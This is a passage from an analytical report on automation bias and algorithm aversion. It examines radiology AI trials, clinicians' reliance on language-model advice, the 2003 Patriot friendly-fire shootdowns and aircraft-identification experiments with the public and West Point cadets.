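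The evidence comes from just eighteen experiments, only some of which measured what happened when the automation failed. Failures must also be rare to surprise participants, so each participant provides data on very few of them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators and did not find it. The pattern is well supported in simple laboratory tasks, but it has not been established for trained crews operating complicated systems.

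Lyell and Coiera emphasize how hard the aid's output is to check. On this view, a reliable aid is most dangerous when checking it takes real work, such as comparing a recommended target with several sources of intelligence, and less dangerous when a glance at a gauge is enough. But the students in the flight task needed only to glance at a gauge, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

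People may miss fewer failures in total with a better aid, even if they catch a smaller share of them. If an aid fails to announce 60 of every 1,000 events and people miss 41 percent of those failures, the rate in the flight task, about 25 go unnoticed. If an improved version fails to announce only six and people have stopped checking altogether, six go unnoticed. Complacency can raise the missed share from 41 percent to at most 100 percent, a factor of about 2.4, so it can cancel an improvement only if the aid's failures fall by that factor or less.

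That calculation counts every failure equally. An upgrade might remove 54 harmless failures and leave six that could each bring down an aircraft. If people used to catch most of those six and no longer look, more aircraft are lost after the upgrade, even though the aid has improved and makes no new kind of mistake. Whether this happens depends on which failures the developers removed. They will tend to remove the common ones, because those turn up in testing.

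### Radiologists and artificial intelligence

Radiology offers a better test than experiments with students at a joystick, because the participants are experts, the aids are modern and a missed cancer can be fatal. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for describing findings on breast images. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

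| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did better than the others but still got over half of those cases wrong. This group had only five radiologists, compared with eleven in each of the other groups, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

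The experiment had no unaided readings, so the gap between the two columns mixes the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have been right half the time, about half of the 60-point gap would come from the right suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the figures don't transfer directly to clinical practice.

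In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

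On the 14 harmless cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, a normal breast image on which six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone. The AI put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Only two readers raised a false alarm when they could see these marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

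This AI misled readers much more by leaving cancers unmarked than by marking healthy tissue. Readers always worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice or fatigue might explain the changes. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled it with the AI's mistakes. But the drop of 32 points is too large to dismiss, and it occurred among professional readers.

The strongest evidence in favour of AI support comes from the same field. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious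 areas for them. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so screening with AI detected more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

The trial also measured interval cancers, which are close to a catastrophic error. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more with AI, so the difference could be chance, though a large increase is unlikely. The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous kinds, with 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the other group, and 38 of the larger tumours against 48. On this evidence, the aid improved average performance without making the worst errors more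 common.

Readers lost 32 points of sensitivity in one study, while a whole screening programme gained nearly seven in another. The results differ mostly because the studies counted different cases. Taib and colleagues isolated the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, which made up 14 of the 40 cancers in their test, or 35 percent. Gommers and colleagues counted all cancers, at the rate at which they occur in screening, whether or not the AI was right. If readers always lost 32 points on the cancers that an AI missed, they would need to gain 3.6 points on the rest to break even when the AI missed one cancer in ten, and about 17 points when it missed 35 percent.

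The two systems also used the radiologists differently. In Sweden, the AI also decided which images got a second reader, so it could direct human attention to the doubtful cases. The British readers saw every image with the AI's marks on it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and were more accurate, measured by AUC, with AI support than without it. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* adds that with AI support they spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions. Together with the British result, this suggests that marks draw readers' attention to some places and away from others, which helps when the marks are in the right places.

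A favourable trial of one system doesn't show that the next one will work. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a commentary by Pesapane, recalls computer-aided detection, older software that American clinics widely adopted. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the assumed benefit. Researchers could discover this because screening produces a steady supply of cases and, within a few years, the correct diagnoses. An air-defence force gets neither in peacetime, so it has to rely much more on small experiments like the British one.

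### Language models

Language models might make automation bias worse, because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. There is better evidence on the simpler question of whether people follow a language model when it is wrong.

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some erroneous advice with doctors who received only correct advice. All had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the group with correct advice scored 84.9 percent, and the group with some erroneous advice scored 14 points lower. The gap was 18.3 points on the single most likely diagnosis. Because both groups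 had access to AI, the trial measured the effect of the errors. It does not show how either group would have done without AI, although the newsletter presents the gap as a loss from exposure to AI.

A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support multiplied the probability of an accurate decision by ten (presumably the odds, since a probability can't exceed one), while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The flight task showed the same pattern of a large gain when the aid was right and a loss when it was wrong.

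Bad advice can also make people more confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. In a military headquarters this could matter as much as the wrong answer, because a commander has little reason to ask for a second look at a staff officer's confident assessment.

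Expertise seems to give some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026), radiology residents judged written cases alongside risk estimates from a language model. Those with more training had less than a tenth of the odds of showing the bias, but the study included only about 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller. Dratsch and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, while the 1998 study of pilots did not.

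Outside the laboratory, a chatbot based on a large language model had no visible effect on doctors' judgement in one trial. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), specialists received the chatbot's assessment of some patients before the consultation. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the notes on those patients from the notes on others, and it did little better than chance. If the specialists had simply been copying the chatbot, the notes should have been easier to tell apart. But the comparison covers whole groups of consultations, so it could easily miss a handful of wrong assessments that doctors accepted.

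People may also defer most in such cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes the work of Heudel and colleagues, who say that automation bias is particularly pronounced when a case is ambiguous or rare, when time is short, and when the software makes acceptance the default. A Patriot crew in 2003 could face all of these conditions within the same minute.

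## Over-reliance in air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard. Both times the computer falsely reported a missile. Army psychologists later blamed too much trust in the computer, but investigators also found faulty equipment, missing radio links and loose rules.

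### How a battery worked

A Patriot battery had a radar, a truck-mounted control station and up to sixteen launchers, according to the manufacturer's description in the AI Incident Database. Two of the crew sat side by side at radar screens. The system could handle 90 to 125 tracks at once (UPI, 2003), far more than two people could sort by eye.

The computer counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. An operator who saw a missile symbol and then noticed the missing reply could easily mistake it for new evidence, although the computer had already counted it. The relevant IFF modes on coalition aircraft were Mode 1, which was unencrypted, and Mode 4, which was encrypted.

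Operators could select a track, query it, look at its history and drop it if satisfied that it was friendly. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles. Hawley describes it as mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator could influence the computer's choices. A crew could block automatic launches against a particular track, or order a missile in flight to destroy itself, but had very little time to do either. The Navy pilot died six seconds after radioing that two missiles had been launched.

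Standing orders determined when a crew could fire. Under "weapons free", the crew could engage anything it had not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it could engage only what it had positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", the strictest setting, it could fire only on a specific order or in self-defence.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence dates the loss of the Tornado to 2348 GMT on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. UPI and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) give 24 March. That must be a mistake, because AP reported at the time that the shootdown happened on Sunday the 23rd.

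The jet was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, and its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

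The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. The battery had working Mode 4 equipment, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have made no difference if the aircraft's whole IFF had lost power.

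The crew could not easily ask anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The crew fired, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed.

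Some early reports blamed the dead airmen, saying they had not switched on their IFF, and Government Executive relayed a report that they had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board found that the navigator had not disabled the IFF and that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The two findings are compatible, since the board agreed that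 a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But the IFF failure could lead to the shootdown only because the crew had so little other information about the aircraft.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A day earlier, another Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for the same kind of missile.

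According to press reports, the crew of the battery that locked on to the F-16 had left it in automatic mode while they took cover. If so, over-reliance on a label can't explain the lock-on, because nobody was there to read it. The pilot also made a false-alarm error, mistaking the battery for an enemy one. Allied aircrews had reason to be nervous. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Lambeth, who wrote that several crews had to take evasive action and call for help to escape a Patriot radar lock.

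After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The arrangement was in place on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier with another jet. (Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* has 00:45 local time on 3 April, probably another time-zone difference.)

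According to Central Command's findings, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery first reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more credible. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) cites unnamed Army sources who said the symbol looked more credible than any false track the soldiers had seen before. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war.

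The officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, but either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The second look did not prevent this because it depended on everyone remembering what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

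The Washington Post reports instead that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary, as worded in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fits Hawley's account better. According to that summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and soldiers violated the proper procedures for doing so. The article is a weak source because it is a rewritten copy of a news report.

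Accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley, whose team read documents from the boards of inquiry, says that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no object, and that the interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The question may be impossible to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. If Hawley is right, a better way of telling jets from missiles would not have removed the false track.

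Another crew apparently caught the same kind of error that night. Riggs's sources say that the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, also began to show the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. Alpha Battery was farther from the front and so had more time.

### Hawley's diagnosis

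In 2004 the Army asked Hawley's team to explain why Patriot crews had made such errors. Major General Vane, who commissioned the study, complained of a lack of vigilance and of "unwarranted trust in automation", a phrase Hawley quotes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The team read the investigators' documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to decisions that engineers and commanders made long before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Operators thus monitored a process they had once controlled. Tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully corrected this, and trainers did not teach crews to expect it.

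After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army made matters worse by cutting training and using less experienced crews. It taught them to react fast, fire early and trust the system without question. Its own board of inquiry criticised the use of "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement. A crew could excel at the drills and feel ready for combat, yet not know enough to challenge a wrong label. Hawley therefore puts little blame on the crews, who mostly did what the Army had trained them to do.

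Hawley had made the same argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the investigators later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Because it came eleven years before the shootdowns, his warning is stronger evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. But Hawley concedes that this kind of research predicts which errors will occur much better than how many there will be or when. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how often a better-trained crew would have fired after seeing the same screens.

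Riggs's reporting suggests that at least some crews were already suspicious of the system. Before the invasion, soldiers in Kuwait were watching a supposed Iraqi missile on their screens when an employee of the manufacturer ran in, shouting at them not to shoot because it was a Navy F-18. Their battalion commander later demanded an explanation for the repeated false missiles. A soldier in the crew that intercepted the first real missile said he had wondered whether it was real. On the day after White's death, the battery that had fired saw fifteen ballistic missiles at once while cut off from its command centre. It had authority to shoot but held fire because its commanders no longer trusted the system.

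Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, but US batteries fired on only eleven targets in the whole war. Many of the false tracks may not have threatened anything the batteries were defending, in which case nobody had to decide what to do about them. Even so, "without question" seems to describe these crews' training better than what they did. In the F/A-18 case, soldiers who would have doubted a single screen may have been persuaded because several agreed.

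Automation bias in the strict sense also requires that the operator had evidence against the computer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little, because their radio link was poor and the aircraft was silent. In the F/A-18 case, according to Riggs, the operators could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or a jet, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check, so the operators seem more to have lacked time than to have refused to look.

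### Faults that better judgement could not repair

Even a crew with the right amount of trust in the system would have had bad information. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" during the war and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness already familiar from exercises. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, transponders had jammed in earlier tests because too many systems queried them at once.

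A 1988 exercise suggests how much IFF matters. UPI reports that when the organisers jammed both IFF and radio, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly fighters that strayed into missile zones 50 percent of the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6 percent. That is still high, and the result may not carry over to combat, but no training reform in the Patriot record has a measured effect that large.

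Units in different places also did not tell one another about the anomalies they saw, as the U.S. Army's internal paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) acknowledges. According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never heard about them. A warning could have given crews a reason to check, although it would not have corrected the software.

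The rules of engagement are harder to judge. UPI reports that in the 1991 war the batteries were on "weapons hold" and never fired on an allied aircraft, which suggests that strict rules can prevent fratricide. But "weapons hold" still permits self-defence, and both aircraft in 2003 appeared to be missiles aimed at a battery, so the strictest setting might not have saved them. The British board criticised the rules for anti-radiation missiles for doing too little to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft mislabelled as one.

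Over-reliance was therefore one of several causes, and it probably contributed more to one shootdown than the other. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado even with the same Patriot crew and training. In the F/A-18 case, soldiers did believe a false report, but the launch also depended on an officer misunderstanding the automatic mode.

### Two shootdowns out of how many?

The two shootdowns look alarming as a share of the 11 US engagements (18 percent) but negligible as a share of the 41,000 sorties (about one in 20,000). If every Patriot unit had seen every flight once, there would have been roughly 2.5 million observations, and the shootdowns would come to about one in 1.2 million.

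The rate per sortie roughly answers a pilot's question about the chance of being shot down by a Patriot on one flight. The rate per engagement answers a commander's question about the chance, when a battery fires, that it is firing at a friend. Base rates explain most of the gap between them. If *N* friendly flights each run a risk *f* of being engaged, and Patriots engage *M* enemy missiles, the friendly share of engagements is

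*f·N / (f·N + M)*

With *f* at 2 in 41,000 and *M* at nine, the share is two in eleven, or 18 percent. If Patriots had also engaged 81 more Iraqi missiles, the share would have fallen to two in 92, or about 2 percent, but the risk to pilots would have been the same. With no Iraqi missiles at all, it would have been 100 percent. The share therefore depends on the number of missiles Iraq fired as well as on Patriot's performance.

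The sortie figure also makes the system look safer than it was, because most of the 41,000 flights were probably never in much danger. They had a working IFF, kept to a safe route or stayed out of range. The risk fell mainly on the few aircraft that went silent or coincided with a false track near a battery that was free to fire. The Board's public summary gives no count of those aircraft, and its full report is secret.

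Two events are also too few to measure a rate precisely. If wars like this one had two shootdowns on average, about one in seven would have none, and about one in seven would have four or more.

When US batteries fired at something labelled a ballistic missile, the label was right nine times out of ten. They fired only once at something labelled an anti-radiation missile, and the target was the Tornado. One case proves little, but it fits the British criticism of the criteria and suggests that crews should not have trusted the two labels equally.

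### Real missiles without the automation

Without the automation, crews would probably have stopped few or none of the nine ballistic missiles. Hawley considers the process too complex and too fast for people to perform directly, and Riggs describes targets moving at up to three times the speed of sound. Operators could still have approved the computer's solutions, but they would have needed the computer to produce them.

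Nobody can know what the nine missiles would have hit, but the Defense Science Board says that all of them threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and a hundred helicopters at one camp. The automation prevented more deaths than it caused if the nine missiles would together have killed more than three people, which seems likely but isn't certain.

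However, high automation does not guarantee successful interceptions. In 1991 the Pentagon first claimed that Patriots had shot down 41 of the 42 Scud missiles they targeted. UPI reports that Congress's auditors later put the success rate at about 9 percent. The 2003 result is more convincing because the Board could check most of the interceptions against other sensors.

The Army could have restricted part of the Patriot system and kept the rest. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence against what it took to be an anti-radiation missile, so narrower criteria for that classification would have left the defence against ballistic missiles intact. They would also have somewhat increased the risk from real anti-radiation missiles that did not meet the criteria.

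Waiting longer before firing is another partial remedy. In a simulation presented in 1995, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft strayed for at least 90. When crews waited 60 seconds, the likelihood of fratricide fell by 86 percent and no additional hostile aircraft got through. But the simulation dealt with aircraft, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they faced a missile. They had only about a minute in total, and a real missile could have destroyed their radar and killed them during a 60-second wait.

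Saving the F/A-18 without weakening the missile defence would have been harder, because the false track looked like the kind of target that needs a fast response. Alpha Battery had time to check its data. A battery at the predicted point of impact had much less time, and requiring the same check there would sometimes have let a real missile through.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, went further and barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriots needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested.

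### The four premises

Patriot clearly outperformed unaided people at intercepting ballistic missiles. It is less clear that the system identified objects more accurately than people, given the false tracks that Riggs describes. The premise that an aid errs less often than people on average is therefore well supported only for interception.

The Patriot shootdowns give mixed support to the premise that operators follow an aid when it is wrong. The crews who shot down the two jets acted on false reports, but Alpha Battery checked a false report and held its fire. In the laboratory, people miss more of an aid's failures when it is usually right. That finding also poorly fits the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown, because its soldiers had seen the system fail repeatedly.

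The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence that an aid's errors cluster in unusual cases. The aircraft's IFF failed without warning, and it descended towards a battery that lacked codes and a proper link to headquarters. The board thought a better-informed crew would probably have recognised the aircraft, which suggests that people could have done better than the computer in that case. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this pattern less well, because false missile tracks had become almost routine by April.

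The premise that the errors are harmful and repeated is easier to support. They killed three people, and two batteries and a command centre in the same battalion accepted the same false missile as real within seconds.

Patriot's automation probably caused a kind of fratricide that a slower system would have avoided, but it probably also prevented deaths from ballistic missiles. These findings therefore don't establish that the automation increased catastrophic errors overall. The case is stronger evidence against using one level of trust, and one automatic mode, for very different targets.

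### What the Army changed

The most direct fix was a control called Weapon Safe, which lets launchers stay ready while the system waits for an operator to consent to each engagement. An order to ready the launchers therefore no longer amounts to an order to fire. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radio for battalion command centres, and software that better identifies objects and matches tracks from different radars. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

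Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley agrees with the Defense Science Board that heavy missile attacks call for a highly automatic mode, because such attacks could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. The Board still wanted more human oversight, and it expected future batteries to face aircraft and missiles at the same time. The Army therefore needs crews who can tell which kind of battle they are in and change the settings in time.

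Training changed less than the equipment. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, an Army research report, describes a desktop trainer built for less experienced crews to practice complex cases. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events differed from the script.

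## Rejecting correct advice: algorithm aversion and the aircraft identification experiments

The Patriot commanders ignored fifteen reported missiles on the day after Lieutenant White's death. They were right to distrust their computer, because they had seen the system report missiles that did not exist. If the fifteen missiles had been real, the same distrust could have led to many deaths. Rejecting an algorithm counts as algorithm aversion only if its advice is better than the alternative, so the commanders' distrust was not an example of it.

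Confidence in one's first answer can also look like algorithm aversion, but a confident person would ignore a human adviser too. Experimenters can tell the two apart by attributing the same advice to an algorithm in some cases and a human analyst in others. They also have to know how often the advice is right, to rule out justified distrust.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that operators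 often commit both misuse and disuse.

Seeing a machine fail is one cause of disuse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. A crew that sees one false track in an exercise might therefore reject an aid that is still more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), by the same psychologists, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An operator who can only accept or refuse a recommendation can't modify it.

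### An aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested for both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples represented only city dwellers.

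Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail, the same task that the West Point cadets did later. After practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In each round they gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and they made the advice right or wrong at random. These variations produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

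Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised this rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Participants switched more often on a human's advice than on an AI's when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but less often when the adviser was described as still in training. Self-confidence also affected switching. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

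The article's main result is that participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index that combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and answers to two quiz questions. The switching rate was about 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, people with the least background distrust AI, those with a little trust it too much, and those with a strong background trust it about as much as they should.

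However, the curve measures reliance, not error. The advice was right about half the time, so a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one. Beginners who switched in 25 percent of rounds therefore did not necessarily make more mistakes than experts who switched in 16 percent. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people with real knowledge of AI, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

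A result in the article's appendix is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. It covers people who had done badly during practice, and counts only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About half of these switches were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Knowledge of AI may have helped them decide when to take advice, although people who know more about AI probably differ from others in other ways too.

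Advice that is right only half the time is much less accurate than any a military would knowingly buy. The advisers described as thoroughly tested were no more accurate than the others, so participants gained nothing by trusting the description.

### Cadets and civilians

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to the 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

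| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, from a regression | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The second and fourth rows give different rates for this mistake because they use different totals. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could make the mistake. The regression covers only rounds with wrong advice, which roughly halves the total and doubles the rate, to 18 percent for the public (143 of about 796) and 8 percent for the cadets (20 of about 258). These higher figures are the better measure of how likely somebody is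 to follow an aid when it is wrong.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. The experimenters did not train anyone, although Defense One ran the story under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. They compared two groups that already differed in many ways. The cadets were more often male, came from one country instead of nine, and had averaged 77 percent in practice, compared with the public's 52 percent. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and trust in AI. But none of those factors, including AI background, predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the result gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

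Skill at identifying aircraft could have either reduced or increased how often wrong advice misled people. Skilled people have reason to stick to their answers. But wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, so the cadets probably had more chances to be misled than the public did.

The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described, switching nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested one as for one still in training. The public switched about equally often for both. In service, where testing should be some indication of accuracy, the cadets' habit would be useful. The overall switching rate is 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the public in the paper's text, but 14 and 23 percent in its tables. The cadets switched less often in both versions.

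The cadets faced no incoming missile, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment measured commission errors but not omission errors. Defense One quotes Horowitz as saying that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### How much good advice did they reject?

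Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that the cadets were as prone to this as the public. The numbers behind that conclusion are doubtful. The 45.1 and 44.4 percent are also shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. As shares of only the rounds in which the advice was correct, they are about 90 percent. Taken literally, that would mean the public accepted correct advice about 10 percent of the time and wrong advice 18 percent of the time.

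A more likely explanation is that the count includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper's totals are close to these figures, at 1,592 and 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds.

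If this explanation is correct, the cadets may also have been better than the public at accepting corrections. If both groups' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, the cadets rejected about half of the corrections they needed, and the public about four fifths. These estimates are very rough, especially for the cadets, because they depend on about 60 rounds and on practice scores from an easier version of the task.

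The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The comparison with human analysts suggests that confidence explains more than distrust does. Cadets and members of the public each switched answers about as often on a human's advice as on an AI's, so neither group seems to have particularly disliked algorithms.

### Both faults in one operator

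The same person can reject good advice in one round and accept bad advice in the next. Suppose an operator working alone identifies about 77 percent of aircraft correctly. When the operator is wrong and the aid is right, the operator switches to the aid's answer half the time. When the operator is right and the aid is wrong, the operator switches one time in ten. These rates roughly match the estimates for the cadets. A second operator is half as likely to switch in either case, doing so a quarter of the time when the aid is right and one time in twenty when it is wrong.

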